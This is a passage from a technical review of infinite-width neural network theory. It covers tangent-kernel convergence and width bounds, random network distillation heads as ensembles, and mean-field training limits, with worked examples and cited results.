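The same solution describes the first-order Taylor expansion of the network around its starting weights, which is a linear model in the weights. For squared loss and a small enough learning rate, Lee and colleagues prove that the outputs of the network and of this linear model differ by order 1/√M at all times. The usual proof multiplies the second derivative of the network by the squared distance that the weights move. Zhu shows that this works if the distance is the Euclidean length of the whole vector of weight changes. If the distance is instead the movement of the unit that moves most, the bound on the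 second derivative grows as √M and the proof fails.

Suppose σ(z) = max(0, z) and the only training input has length 1 and target 1. The kernel matrix is then the number 1, so the error shrinks as $e^{-t}$. The average prediction over random initialisations, at an angle φ from the training input, approaches Θ(φ), which is 0.47 at 60° and 0.16 at 90°.

Individual networks scatter widely around these averages. Even at infinite width, the final prediction has a standard deviation of 0.57 at 60° and 0.68 at 90°, because one training point removes only part of the random starting function. The output at every time is a linear function of $f_0$, so it remains a Gaussian process throughout training. Lee and colleagues confirmed the predicted mean and spread with 100 networks of 8,192 units per layer. Zhu and El Khoury and colleagues remove the random part by initialising the units in pairs with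 equal input weights and opposite output weights, so the network's output starts at exactly zero.

*Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (Marreddy and Liu, 2026) analyses two training inputs separated by a small angle. The kernel matrix has 1 on the diagonal and some c < 1 off it, so its eigenvalues are 1 + c, with eigenvector (1, 1), and 1 − c, with eigenvector (1, −1). The network therefore learns the average of the two targets quickly and their difference slowly.

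At an angle of 10°, c is about 0.958, which gives rates of 1.958 and 0.042. Suppose the targets are 1 and 0.8 and the output starts at zero. At t = 5, the network has learned the average of the targets almost perfectly but still misses 81% of their difference. Only 0.8% of the starting loss remains, because the difference is small. With targets 1 and −1, the whole error lies in the slow direction, and 66% of the loss remains at t = 5.

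A guarantee based only on the smallest eigenvalue has to assume the second case. Marreddy and Liu argue that real data resemble the first, since similar inputs usually have similar labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the squared component of the labels along each eigenvector was roughly proportional to the square of that eigenvector's eigenvalue, except for the few largest eigenvalues. Their loss estimate uses all the eigenvalues and follows the measured training curve of a five-layer network, whereas the bound from the smallest eigenvalue is almost flat.

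The unequal rates also motivate early stopping, which fits the directions with large eigenvalues but not the slower, often noisier ones. For 512 digit images, Jacot and colleagues found that the kernel's three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, and that the eigenvector for the largest was nearly constant.

### Conditions and width requirements

The theory requires λ₀ > 0. Two identical inputs with different targets violate this condition, since no function can fit both. Jacot and colleagues prove that the condition holds for distinct inputs of length 1 and networks with at least one hidden layer, provided σ is not a polynomial and has a bounded slope. The eigenvalue λ₀ can still be very small. For two inputs at a small angle φ it is about φ/(2π), so halving φ multiplies the width n⁴/λ₀⁴ by about 16.

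Zhu calculated what the theorem requires for tanh units and random inputs, where λ₀ was between about 0.05 and 0.09:

| Sufficient number of units | 16 points in 8 dimensions | 32 points in 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| For the kernel to start close to its limit | 1.8–2.7 × 10⁸ | 3.9–9.0 × 10⁸ |
| For the kernel to stay close during training | 2.5–5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0–5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

Almost all of the requirement comes from the drift. The sharper variance estimate does not help, since it concerns only the start of training. Zhu acknowledges that no one trains networks of this size.

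Other width conditions come with different guarantees. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) traces the requirements from order n⁶/λ₀⁴ in early results to a later result in which the square root of the number of weights only has to exceed the number of training points. According to Marreddy and Liu, a width that grows as a power of log n can be enough for networks with one hidden layer trained on classification with the logistic loss, assuming a margin between the classes. Their own theorem predicts the whole loss curve instead of only bounding it, but its width requirement depends much more strongly on the smallest eigenvalue. For one hidden layer and a typical starting error per training point of order 1, the required width grows at least as fast as $n^5/\lambda_0^{10}$.

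These widths are sufficient but not necessary, and in experiments much narrower networks already match the infinite-width predictions well. Jacot and colleagues trained networks with 50 units per layer on four points, and the distribution of their final outputs was already close to the infinite-width prediction. Lee and colleagues found close agreement for a residual network (a standard image architecture) with 1,024 channels, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. But the agreement worsened with more training data, and also late in training with cross-entropy, a classification loss under which the network's outputs can grow without limit.

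### The objection that the features stay fixed

In the kernel limit, a hidden unit's response to an input changes by order 1/√M, which vanishes as M grows. The kernel depends only on the architecture and the starting distribution, so the data do not affect which inputs the network treats as similar. Halverson concludes that "this cannot be the crux of deep learning." Huang and Deng likewise argue that a fixed kernel cannot describe how practical networks reorganise their internal representations.

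St-Arnaud (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, disputes the premise with a theorem that the activations of the last hidden layer do not remain constant. The disagreement depends partly on how one measures change. Each of the M activations changes by order 1/√M, so the vector of all activations moves a distance of order 1. This distance is negligible compared with the vector's length, of order √M, but the movement lines up with the output weights and is large enough to change the prediction. Jacot and colleagues similarly noted in 2018 that the changes in individual activations shrink while their collective effect remains significant. These changes do not make the kernel depend on the data.

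Fixed features can also be good enough. Lee and colleagues report that infinitely wide networks matched or beat finite ones for many fully connected architectures, but finite networks did better among convolutional architectures without pooling. El Khoury and colleagues prove that networks with one hidden layer, trained in the kernel regime and stopped early, reach the best possible worst-case error rate for target functions of a given smoothness, up to logarithmic factors. Learned features may still do better on targets with additional structure, such as dependence on only a few directions of the input.

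Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, goes further and argues that an infinitely wide layer does not need feature learning, because it already contains every feature training could have produced and the output weights only have to emphasise the useful ones. The theorem shows that suitable output weights exist, but gradient descent on the output weights alone, starting from zero with squared loss, finds the smallest weights that fit the training points. Their predictions on new inputs can differ from those of a network with learned features.

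Sernau also tested the idea in a six-layer transformer trained on web text. Replacing the feedforward layers with the standard kernel gave worse results than ordinary layers of the same width, even when those layers had frozen features. Feature learning cannot explain the gap with the frozen layers, because neither version learned features. A kernel that imitates the adaptive optimiser Adam closed that gap, which suggests that the optimiser caused at least part of it. The experiment does not show that the kernel matches layers that learn their features, and Sernau left that question to future work.

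More recent, small-scale evidence favours feature learning. El Khoury and colleagues trained networks on a synthetic problem with two nested regressions, dividing the sum over units by M instead of √M so that features could change. Test loss was lowest with small starting weights, which let the features change most, and rose as larger starting weights brought the networks closer to the kernel regime.

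Marreddy and Liu defend the kernel limit for a different reason, which is that theorists can prove much more about it than about networks that learn features. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) illustrates the trade-off. Its theorem allows the weights to move far from their starting values and needs just one wide block near the output, whose width grows only linearly with the amount of data. But it guarantees only that training approaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero, and the network may not fit the data there.

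## Many output heads on a very wide shared network

The networks in the previous section had one output. If such a network instead has M output heads that read its last hidden layer, the heads share all the hidden weights, so training one head changes the features that the others use. This influence vanishes in the kernel limit. Random network distillation, a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, uses networks of this kind, and in the kernel limit we can describe exactly what their heads measure.

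### Copying a random network to detect novelty

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) developed the method in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* for reinforcement learning agents that rarely receive rewards. The agent gets a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. A target network has fixed random weights. A predictor network starts from its own random weights and learns to reproduce the target's M outputs on the states the agent has visited. The bonus is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, which should be small near familiar states and larger elsewhere.

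Earlier bonuses rewarded errors in predicting the next observation, which attracts an agent to anything random, such as a television showing static. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with such a bonus kept moving between two rooms because the game sometimes repeated the agent's actions at random, which made each crossing unpredictable. The new bonus rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed network, which has no such randomness. With it, an agent averaged 8,152 points in this game, compared with 2,497 without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. In Pitfall!, it found no rewards.

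The predictor could in principle learn to copy the target everywhere, which would remove the signal. Burda and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits by training the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit. The error on new images of that other digit was high when the training data contained few examples of it, and fell as the number of examples grew.

They also suggested treating each output as one member of an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random initialisations. Ensemble members tend to disagree where the data do not determine the answer, so the variance of their predictions is a common measure of uncertainty. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that this interpretation is exact for infinitely wide networks.

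### The error of a single head

Let u be the predictor, g the target and ε = u − g the error of one head. The two networks have the same architecture, and the predictor trains by gradient flow on the squared error. Since g does not move, the error follows the linear equation of the kernel limit and converges to

$$\varepsilon_\infty(x) = \varepsilon_0(x) - k(x)^\top \Theta^{-1} \varepsilon_0(X),$$

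where $\varepsilon_0(X)$ lists the starting errors on the training inputs. The final error is zero at every training input. Elsewhere it is Gaussian with mean zero, because ε₀ is the difference between two independent Gaussian processes.

An ordinary network trained on labels obeys the same formula, plus a term that depends on the labels but not on the starting weights. The variance of its prediction over random starts, σ²(x), is therefore the same for all labels. This is why a method that never sees the labels can match an ensemble that does. The error ε has variance 2σ²(x), because the predictor and the target each contribute a random function, so half the squared error has mean σ²(x). (The printed Corollary 3.2 omits the half, but its proof includes it.)

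With one training input of length 1 and max(0, z) units, σ² is 0.015 for a new input at 10° to the training input, 0.32 at 60° and 0.46 at 90°, so it grows with distance from the data, as intended.

### Why the heads do not influence one another

The last hidden layer supplies the K features, so K is now also the width of the network. With one hidden layer, head m computes

$$f_m(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{mk}\, \sigma(v_k^\top x).$$

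At finite K, the untrained heads share a covariance that depends on the random hidden weights. As K grows, this covariance tends to a constant and the heads become independent, like the units of a second hidden layer in the previous section.

During training, an error of head m′ at the input x′ can move head m at x only through the hidden weights. The strength of this effect is an entry of the tangent kernel between the two heads:

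$$\Theta_{mm'}(x,x') = \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{mk}\,a_{m'k}\,\sigma'(v_k^\top x)\,\sigma'(v_k^\top x')\;x^\top x' \qquad (m \neq m').$$

Each term has mean zero because the two output weights are independent. The average therefore tends to zero, with a typical size of order 1/√K. Training moves the hidden weights, but a change that corrects one head raises another head's output through some units and lowers it through others, and these effects cancel when there are very many units.

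In the infinite-width limit, each head's path during training depends only on its own starting function and target. The starting functions are independent, so the heads stay independent throughout gradient flow. This is Proposition 3.3 of Zanger and colleagues, who extend the argument to deep networks by induction over the layers. In random network distillation, the target's outputs are independent for the same reason, so the errors of the M heads are independent draws from one Gaussian.

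### M heads count as M + 1 networks

A sum of M squared standard normal variables has a chi-squared distribution with M degrees of freedom, written χ²(M). The M errors at an input x have variance 2σ²(x), so

$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \varepsilon_m(x)^2 \;\sim\; \frac{\sigma^2(x)}{M}\,\chi^2(M).$$

By Theorem 3.4, the sample variance of M + 1 separately trained networks has exactly this distribution. The extra network is needed because the ensemble's mean must be estimated, which uses one degree of freedom, whereas the errors of distillation heads have mean zero. The equality holds for the whole distribution at a given input, so it also describes how far a single trained predictor may be from the average.

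Adding heads does not change the mean of the signal. It only reduces the noise, whose relative standard deviation is √(2/M).

| Heads M | 1 | 8 | 32 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with the same distribution | 2 networks | 9 networks | 33 networks | 201 networks |
| Relative standard deviation | 141% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Range that holds 95% of estimates, as a multiple of σ² | 0.001 to 5.0 | 0.27 to 2.2 | 0.57 to 1.5 | 0.81 to 1.2 |

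In the example with one training input, a single head's signal at 60° falls below the average signal at 10° in about 17% of initialisations, so an unfamiliar input often looks familiar. With eight heads this happens about once in 24,000 initialisations. Eight heads are therefore plenty for telling such different inputs apart, although their estimates of σ² are still typically off by half. Halving this error always takes four times as many heads.

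An extra head adds only one row of output weights, while an extra ensemble member adds a whole network. If the theorem held at finite width, one predictor and one target with 200 heads each would replace 201 networks.

### How closely finite networks match

Zanger and colleagues tested the equivalence on two-layer networks with a smooth activation function, all trained by full-batch gradient descent. They drew 10 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs from a three-dimensional Gaussian and labelled the training inputs with a simple polynomial. They compared the variance of 512 separate networks to the error of one predictor with 512 heads.

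The average squared discrepancy between the two measures fell steeply as the width grew, and the decline was already visible at practical widths. On individual test inputs, the two measures also became more closely correlated and closer in scale. With 512 heads or networks, each estimate has a relative noise of about 6%, so the two would typically differ by about 9% even at infinite width.

The experiment supports the theorem where it should hold best, with ten training points and a smooth target function. It used 512 heads throughout, so it does not show how the agreement depends on the number of heads. Reinforcement learning also departs from the theory because agents collect new data as they train. Zanger and colleagues leave open how the equivalence changes in that case, or when the networks learn features.

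They also changed the target so that the errors have a Bayesian meaning. Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution over functions and conditions it on the data. The ensemble variance σ² is not generally the result of such a procedure, because the untrained network has the covariance Q while training follows the different kernel Θ. The modified target is a random function with covariance Θ − Q, built from the gradients of the predictor's starting output with respect to its hidden weights. The starting error then has covariance Θ, and the final error has variance

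$$\Theta(x,x) - k(x)^\top \Theta^{-1} k(x),$$

which is the Bayesian posterior variance for a Gaussian process with prior covariance Θ. In the example, it is 0.08 at 10°, 0.78 at 60° and 0.97 at 90°. Adding one head's error to an estimate of the mean prediction gives a random sample from the posterior, so M heads give M independent samples. In the same experiment, this version also approached its ensemble counterpart as the width grew.

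### Uncertainty about future rewards

Standard random network distillation measures only whether the current input is unfamiliar, but an agent in a familiar state may plan to do something it has never tried. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the predictor by temporal differences, with the artificial reward g(x) − γg(x′) for a move from x to x′. The target g is by construction the value function for this reward. The predictor can recover g if the data cover everything the agent's policy will do. Otherwise, other functions also satisfy the temporal-difference equations, and an error remains. In the kernel limit, the error over M heads again has the distribution of the sample variance of M + 1 networks, which now learn value functions.

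They tested the method in a grid world where an agent must open a door of a given colour. The training data came from a policy that failed systematically on some tasks, such as opening doors in the north wall. Before each attempt, the agent could reject a fixed number of tasks, so it scored well if it recognised the ones it could not do. The average returns on the largest grid were as follows.

| Method for rejecting tasks | Average return |
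|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.39 |
| Standard random network distillation | 2.25 |
| Ensemble of 3 networks | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 networks | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 networks | 6.53 |
| Multi-headed predictor trained by temporal differences | 6.72 |

The 90% confidence intervals of the last two rows overlap, so the multi-headed predictor matched the largest ensemble but did not clearly beat it. Its performance varied with network width much as the other agents' did. These returns are weaker evidence for the chi-squared law than a direct comparison of variances would be, because they depend only on which tasks look most uncertain.

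### Sending the head count to infinity first

All these results let the width K go to infinity while the number of heads M stays fixed. Once the heads are independent, letting M grow as well removes the noise in the signal. A calculation for untrained networks shows that adding heads at a fixed width does not remove all the noise.

Take one hidden layer of max(0, z) units and an input of length 1. As M grows at fixed K, half the mean squared error converges to the average of two random covariances, one from the predictor's hidden weights and one from the target's. This average still varies between initialisations, with a relative standard deviation of √(5/(2K)), or about 7% at K = 512. The total relative variance is approximately

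$$\frac{2}{M} + \frac{5}{2K}.$$

At K = 512, the second term is larger than the first when there are more than about 410 heads. Separate networks do not have this floor, because each has its own independently initialised hidden weights.

Training adds a further effect, the combined pull of the heads on the features. The following estimate of its size is a heuristic, not a theorem. With one hidden layer, the input weights of unit k obey

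$$\frac{dv_k}{dt} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_{m=1}^{M} a_{mk} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_m(x_i)\,\sigma'(v_k^\top x_i)\,x_i .$$

The output weights $a_{mk}$ have random signs and the errors are of order 1, so the sum over the M heads is of order √M and each unit moves at a speed of order √(M/K). The time needed to remove the errors does not depend on M, because each head's own kernel does not. During training, each unit therefore moves a distance of order √(M/K), while its starting weights are of order 1. Dividing the loss by M would not shorten this distance, since gradient flow would follow the same path more slowly.

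The interference between heads is also of order √(M/K), because it is the sum of effects from the other M − 1 heads, each acting through a kernel entry of order 1/√K with a random sign.

The estimate assumes that the output weights are independent of the errors, but each head's initial error depends on its own weights through its starting output. This dependence adds a systematic effect of order M/K, which is negligible when M is much smaller than K but dominates once M exceeds K. The estimate also assumes a fixed number of training inputs and a training time that does not grow.

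Keeping the pull at 10% would require 100 shared units per head (K = 100M), so a predictor with 200 heads, enough for 10% noise, would need 20,000 shared units. The kernel should change less than the individual units do, by an amount of order M/K, because movements with random signs largely cancel when averaged over units.

As M goes to infinity at fixed K, the pull does not vanish, and the heads determine how the features move, as in the frozen-head limit.

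### Evidence from Bayesian networks with many outputs

Bayesian networks offer a partial test of the estimate. They condition a random network on the data instead of training it by gradient flow, but their heads share features in the same way. Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues (2024), in *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks*, study networks without activation functions, for which they obtain exact formulas at finite width. With one hidden layer, the width enters the distribution of the M outputs only through the M by M matrix

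$$G = \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k a_k^\top,$$

where $a_k$ lists the M output weights that read unit k. This matrix gives the covariance between heads, and it is the counterpart of the head matrix with the roles of M and K exchanged. By the calculation used for the head matrix, its typical distance from the identity, relative to the identity's size, is √((M + 1)/K). Without activation functions, the off-diagonal entries of G times $x^\top x'$ are also the kernel entries through which heads interfere at the start of gradient flow. The estimate √(M/K) therefore has the right size for the interference in these networks, although this says nothing about how far the features move.

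Bassetti and colleagues also show that, with M and the number of training points fixed, G tends to the identity after conditioning on the data. The probability of any other value G = Q falls roughly as $e^{-K I(Q)}$, where I(Q) does not depend on the data. For two heads with a correlation of 0.5, I is about 0.14, so this correlation is extremely unlikely with 100 units. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) likewise derives independent outputs at infinite width and finds that the data do not change the distribution of the last hidden layer.

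The features do respond when M is comparable to K. Given the features, the heads are independent, so the data contribute M separate terms to the log-probability of a set of features. The prior's penalty for changing the features grows with K, so how much they change depends on M/K. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, found this pattern in deep linear networks. When the width equalled the number of outputs, the similarities between inputs moved closer to the similarities between their labels with each layer. In wider networks the prior dominated, and the features became insensitive to the labels.

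*A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods* (2021) takes a different limit, in which the number of outputs goes to infinity together with the layer widths. The contribution of the data then grows as fast as that of the prior, so the features still depend on the data. Real data sets have finitely many outputs, but the result confirms that heads need not become independent when M and K grow together.

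### Two tasks that help each other at infinite width

Independence is a drawback when the heads learn related tasks. *How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning* (Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte, 2021) defines a model as unable to benefit from multi-task learning if removing the data for all other tasks never changes what it learns for a given task. Every kernel method with a fixed kernel and independent outputs, including the kernel limit, fits this definition.

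They then prove that heads can help each other in a different infinite-width limit, which describes networks with max(0, z) activations that minimise the training loss plus a penalty on the squared weights. In their example, the inputs have two coordinates. The first task has six training points that fit the function x₂. The second has four points on a single line, which fit both x₂/2 and (x₁ + 2x₂)/5. Trained alone with a very small penalty, the second head learns (x₁ + 2x₂)/5. Trained together with the first, it learns x₂/2, because the first task makes x₂ the feature that adds less to the penalty.

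The heads interact because the penalty on a feature effectively depends on the length of a vector whose entries measure how much each head uses that feature. If other heads already use the feature heavily, one more head adds little to this length. For example, raising the first entry of (0, 100, 100) from 0 to 1 increases the length by about 0.0035, while the same change to (0, 0, 0) increases it by 1.

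The estimate √(M/K) is zero for two heads at infinite width, yet these heads interact. The estimate describes networks that start from random weights and train for a fixed time without a penalty. Heiss and colleagues instead minimise the penalised loss exactly, which gives a result that does not depend on the starting weights, and then let the width grow. Letting the width of the random network grow to infinity before fitting the data gives a kernel method with independent outputs. Their theorem does not show that gradient descent reaches the minimum.

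Practical training can also leave the regime in which heads are independent. Aitchison trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent and compared its features with the infinite-width prediction. The features differed greatly from the prediction and were close to the similarities between labels, even though the network had only ten outputs.

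## Hidden units as heads, averaged with 1/M: the mean-field limit

In the kernel limit, each hidden unit moves a distance of order 1/√M and the features stay almost as they started. The features can change if we divide the sum over units by M instead of √M and raise the learning rate to match. The prediction is then an average over units,

$$f(x) = \frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} \varphi(\theta_m, x), \qquad \varphi(\theta, x) = a\,\sigma(v^\top x),$$

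where $\theta_m = (a_m, v_m)$ collects the weights of unit m. Each unit contributes only 1/M of the output, so the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights also has a factor of 1/M. A learning rate of M cancels this factor. For the squared loss $\tfrac12\sum_i r_i^2$ with errors $r_i = f(x_i) - y_i$, gradient flow becomes

$$\frac{d\theta_m}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\, \nabla_\theta \varphi(\theta_m, x_i).$$

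The number of units no longer appears, and in a fixed training time each unit moves a distance of order 1.

### Training as the movement of a distribution

The prediction stays the same if we renumber the units or replace each one with two identical copies, so it depends only on how the units are distributed over the possible weights. If μ is this distribution, then $f_\mu(x) = \int \varphi(\theta, x)\,\mu(d\theta)$. For a network with M units, μ puts probability 1/M on each $\theta_m$.

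The errors depend only on μ, so μ also determines the velocity of a unit at any position θ. This velocity is $-\nabla_\theta V(\theta, \mu)$, where

$$V(\theta, \mu) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(f_\mu(x_i) - y_i\right) \varphi(\theta, x_i).$$

The units move like particles sliding down a landscape V that changes as they move. Counting the units that enter and leave each small region gives the mean-field equation,

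$$\frac{\partial \mu_t}{\partial t} = \nabla \cdot \left(\mu_t\, \nabla V(\theta, \mu_t)\right).$$

Four groups published this limit in 2018: Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks*; Chizat and Bach; Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden; and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos.

A finite network satisfies the same equation exactly (Chen, Rotskoff et al., 2022, *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks*). The only difference is that the finite network starts from M points drawn at random from $\mu_0$, while the infinite network starts from $\mu_0$ itself. By the law of large numbers, the distribution of these points approaches $\mu_0$ as M grows, so the finite network approaches the infinite one if similar starting distributions stay similar during training.

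Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, prove this on any finite time interval. They measure similarity by the Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that units must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Their theorem covers Gaussian starting weights, and they prove that the equation has exactly one solution in that case. The theorem does not give the rate at which the error shrinks with M.

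### An example with one input

We can solve the equations completely for a network with σ(z) = z and a single training input x = 1 with target 1. Each unit has two weights, a and v, which start as independent draws from N(0, 1). Gradient flow gives da/dt = −rv and dv/dt = −ra, so the component of (a, v) along (1, 1) grows by a factor $e^{s}$ and the component along (1, −1) shrinks by $e^{-s}$, where ds/dt = −r. As M → ∞, the prediction becomes sinh(2s), and training stops when it reaches 1.

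By then, each unit's component along (1, 1) has grown by a factor of 1.55 and its component along (1, −1) has shrunk to 0.64 of its initial value, so the round Gaussian cloud of units has become elongated. The tangent kernel at the training input, the average of a² + v², has risen from 2 to 2.83. This 41% increase does not vanish at infinite width.

A constant factor α in front of the output connects this limit to the kernel limit. If we also divide the learning rate by α², training stops when α·sinh(2s) = 1, so a larger α means less movement. With α = 10, the kernel changes by only 0.5%. Setting α = √M gives exactly the scaling of the previous kernel calculation. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) uses such a scale parameter to treat both limits together.

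### Comparing each unit with an independent copy

Training makes the units dependent on one another, so the ordinary law of large numbers no longer applies to them. The standard remedy is a coupling argument, which pairs each unit $\theta_m$ with an imaginary copy $\bar\theta_m$ that starts from the same weights but moves with the limit's velocity, $-\nabla V(\bar\theta_m, \mu_t)$.

The path $\mu_t$ is deterministic, so each copy's position depends only on its own starting weights. The copies are therefore independent at all times, and their average prediction differs from $f_{\mu_t}$ by an error ε of order 1/√M. It remains to bound the gap between each unit and its copy.

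A unit's velocity differs from that of its copy for three reasons. The two are at different positions, the other units are not where their copies are, and even the copies do not reproduce the limit exactly. If φ and its derivatives are bounded, each effect is at most a constant C times the corresponding gap. The average distance D between units and copies then satisfies

$$\frac{dD}{dt} \le 2C\,D + C\varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D(t) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left(e^{2Ct} - 1\right).$$

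The second inequality follows from the first by Grönwall's inequality. The distance is of order 1/√M at any fixed time, so this proves convergence to the limit and gives its rate. It also means that any fixed number of units become independent again as M grows, which probabilists call propagation of chaos.

The bound's time dependence is much worse than for frozen heads, where M had to grow like t² to keep the relative error constant. With C = 1, the bound at t = 5 is about 3,400 times as large as at t = 1, and bringing it back down to its t = 1 value would take 12 million times as many units. The bound covers the case where every small deviation reinforces itself, which need not happen. In the example with one input, the stretch factors of a unit and its copy typically differ by 0.61/√M at the end of training, or about 2% for 1,000 units, and the gap stays that size with further training.

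Real training uses finite steps and random data. The 2019 proof accounts for these by also comparing gradient flow with gradient descent, and gradient descent with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step's gradient from a few examples.

The same idea works for deeper networks. *Limiting fluctuation and trajectorial stability of multilayer neural networks* (Pham and Nguyen, 2021) describes a network with any number of layers as a random sample of units from an infinite network, and compares the two as they train.

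### Fluctuations around the limit

At finite M, the prediction fluctuates around its infinite-width limit by order 1/√M. The ordinary central limit theorem describes these fluctuations before training, but training creates a covariance of order 1/M between units, which changes the variance of the fluctuations' limiting Gaussian distribution.

Chen and colleagues calculate the new Gaussian. Let $g_t$ be the limit of √M times the difference between the finite and the infinite network's predictions. Let $\bar g_t$ be the same quantity for a network whose M units are fresh independent draws from $\mu_t$, which is called Monte Carlo resampling. The two satisfy

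$$g_t(x) + \int_0^t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Gamma_{t,s}(x, x_i)\, g_s(x_i)\, ds = \bar g_t(x).$$

For s = t, Γ is the tangent kernel of the limit. The integral describes how training corrects the random error. If a network predicts too high at a training input, training gives its prediction a downward push that the infinite network does not get.

Stochastic gradient descent adds fluctuations from the random choice of data. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2019), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, let the number of steps grow in proportion to M and show that √M times the deviation of the unit distribution from $\mu_t$ converges to a Gaussian process. Each step moves a unit by order 1/M, so the random parts of M steps add up to order √M · 1/M = 1/√M, the same order as the scatter from the starting weights. This noise does not average out across units, because all units are trained on the same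 data.

*Law of Large Numbers and Central Limit Theorem* (Descours, Guillin and colleagues, 2024) repairs several steps of the earlier proofs and extends the theorem to batches of several examples. Averaging over a batch of size B divides the variance of the data noise by B. In the paper's experiments, the total variance across independently trained networks also fell as the batches grew, both on simulated data and in a digit classifier with 10,000 hidden units, which the theorem does not cover.

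They also allow extra Gaussian noise of size $M^{-\kappa}$ in every weight update. Over a number of steps proportional to M, this noise increases each unit's mean squared size by order $M^{1-2\kappa}$. The increase vanishes for large M if κ > 1/2, so the mean-field equation stays the same. The central limit theorem describes deviations multiplied by √M, so there the noise contributes a term of order $M^{3/2-2\kappa}$, which vanishes only if κ > 3/4, the condition in their theorem. At κ = 3/4, in the case they analyse, the mean squared weight gains a term that grows steadily with time, and their simulations with 20,000 units show this drift.

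The limit process in these theorems is the solution of a stochastic equation, which does not directly give the variance of a prediction. Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2026) derive an explicit formula for that variance in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks*. The process has mean zero, and its covariance is found by solving a second equation backwards in time along the path of $\mu_t$.

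The formula could replace an ensemble for measuring how much predictions depend on the random initialisation and the data order, because it doesn't require training several networks independently. The demonstration so far is on a one-dimensional regression problem, and it still involves training one very wide network to approximate the path of $\mu_t$.

### Long training times

The exponential factor in the coupling bound makes it useless for long training. Chen and colleagues avoid this factor by sending M to infinity first and then studying $g_t$ as t grows. Under several sets of assumptions, they show that the time-averaged fluctuations are no larger in the long run than those of Monte Carlo resampling from the final distribution. In these cases, a trained network of M units is at least as accurate as a network of M units drawn directly from the trained infinite network.

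Without a penalty on the weights, the result is stronger. If the infinite network fits the training data exactly and its loss falls fast enough (faster than $t^{-4}$ suffices), the fluctuations at the training inputs vanish at the scale of 1/√M.

The one-input example, which can be solved at every M, behaves this way. Before training, the prediction at x = 1 has a standard deviation of 1/√M, or 0.032 for 1,000 units. Drawing 1,000 fresh units from the final distribution would give a standard deviation of 0.055, because the trained units are larger. Training instead brings the prediction of every finite network to exactly 1. The weights remain partly random, so the final tangent kernel still varies across networks, with a standard deviation of about 0.045.

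With a penalty on the squared output weights, the infinite network generally does not fit the data exactly, and the guaranteed bound on the fluctuations is again the resampling variance. The penalty limits this variance, which is at most a constant times the average squared output weight. Pham and Nguyen show that the fluctuations also vanish for deeper networks and non-convex losses, again assuming that training converges fast enough.

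These theorems assume smooth activation functions, which excludes max(0, z). They also don't cover the opposite order of limits, in which training time goes to infinity before M does.

### When training reaches the minimum

The loss is a convex function of μ if it is convex in the prediction, because mixing two distributions averages their predictions. Convexity removes the usual bad local minima, but training can still get stuck because units move continuously and cannot jump to distant positions.

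In the example, suppose that every unit starts with v = −a. The component along (1, 1) starts at zero and stays there, while the component along (1, −1) shrinks. All the units therefore converge to zero, so the prediction tends to 0 instead of 1 and the loss tends to ½. If even a small share of the units start with a component along (1, 1), that component grows like $e^t$ near the stuck point and the network escapes.

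In 2018, Chizat and Bach proved a theorem about this kind of escape. If the starting distribution leaves no region of the weight space empty and the mean-field flow converges, it converges to a global minimum. The theorem covers networks with max(0, z) units and networks with a single output and bounded activations.

Petit and colleagues extend it to functions such as tanh and GELU, a smooth relative of max(0, z), and to networks with several outputs. For one output, an output weight a has velocity $-g(v)$, where $g(v) = \sum_i r_i\,\sigma(v^\top x_i)$. If the limiting distribution is not a global minimum, g is nonzero for some v. Near that v, output weights with the opposite sign to g(v) grow in magnitude, and there is a region where this growth continues. The initial distribution left no region empty, so a positive share of the units is there. Their mean squared size grows without bound,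 which contradicts the assumption that the distribution converges.

The theorem leaves open whether the flow converges, which Descours and colleagues called a difficult open problem in 2024. Petit and colleagues cite a proof of convergence for the special case of fixed output weights and linearly independent training inputs, where the loss falls exponentially.

Convergence guarantees also exist for training with noise. In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) study deep finite-width networks trained by gradient flow with added Gaussian noise and a penalty on the squared weights. They prove that the expected loss falls exponentially to a floor that depends on the width and the noise level. At the highest noise level the theorem allows, with the output scale held fixed, the required width is of order n²/λ₁² up to logarithmic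 factors, where λ₁ measures how well the first layer separates the n training inputs. Reaching a lower floor requires less noise and therefore more width.

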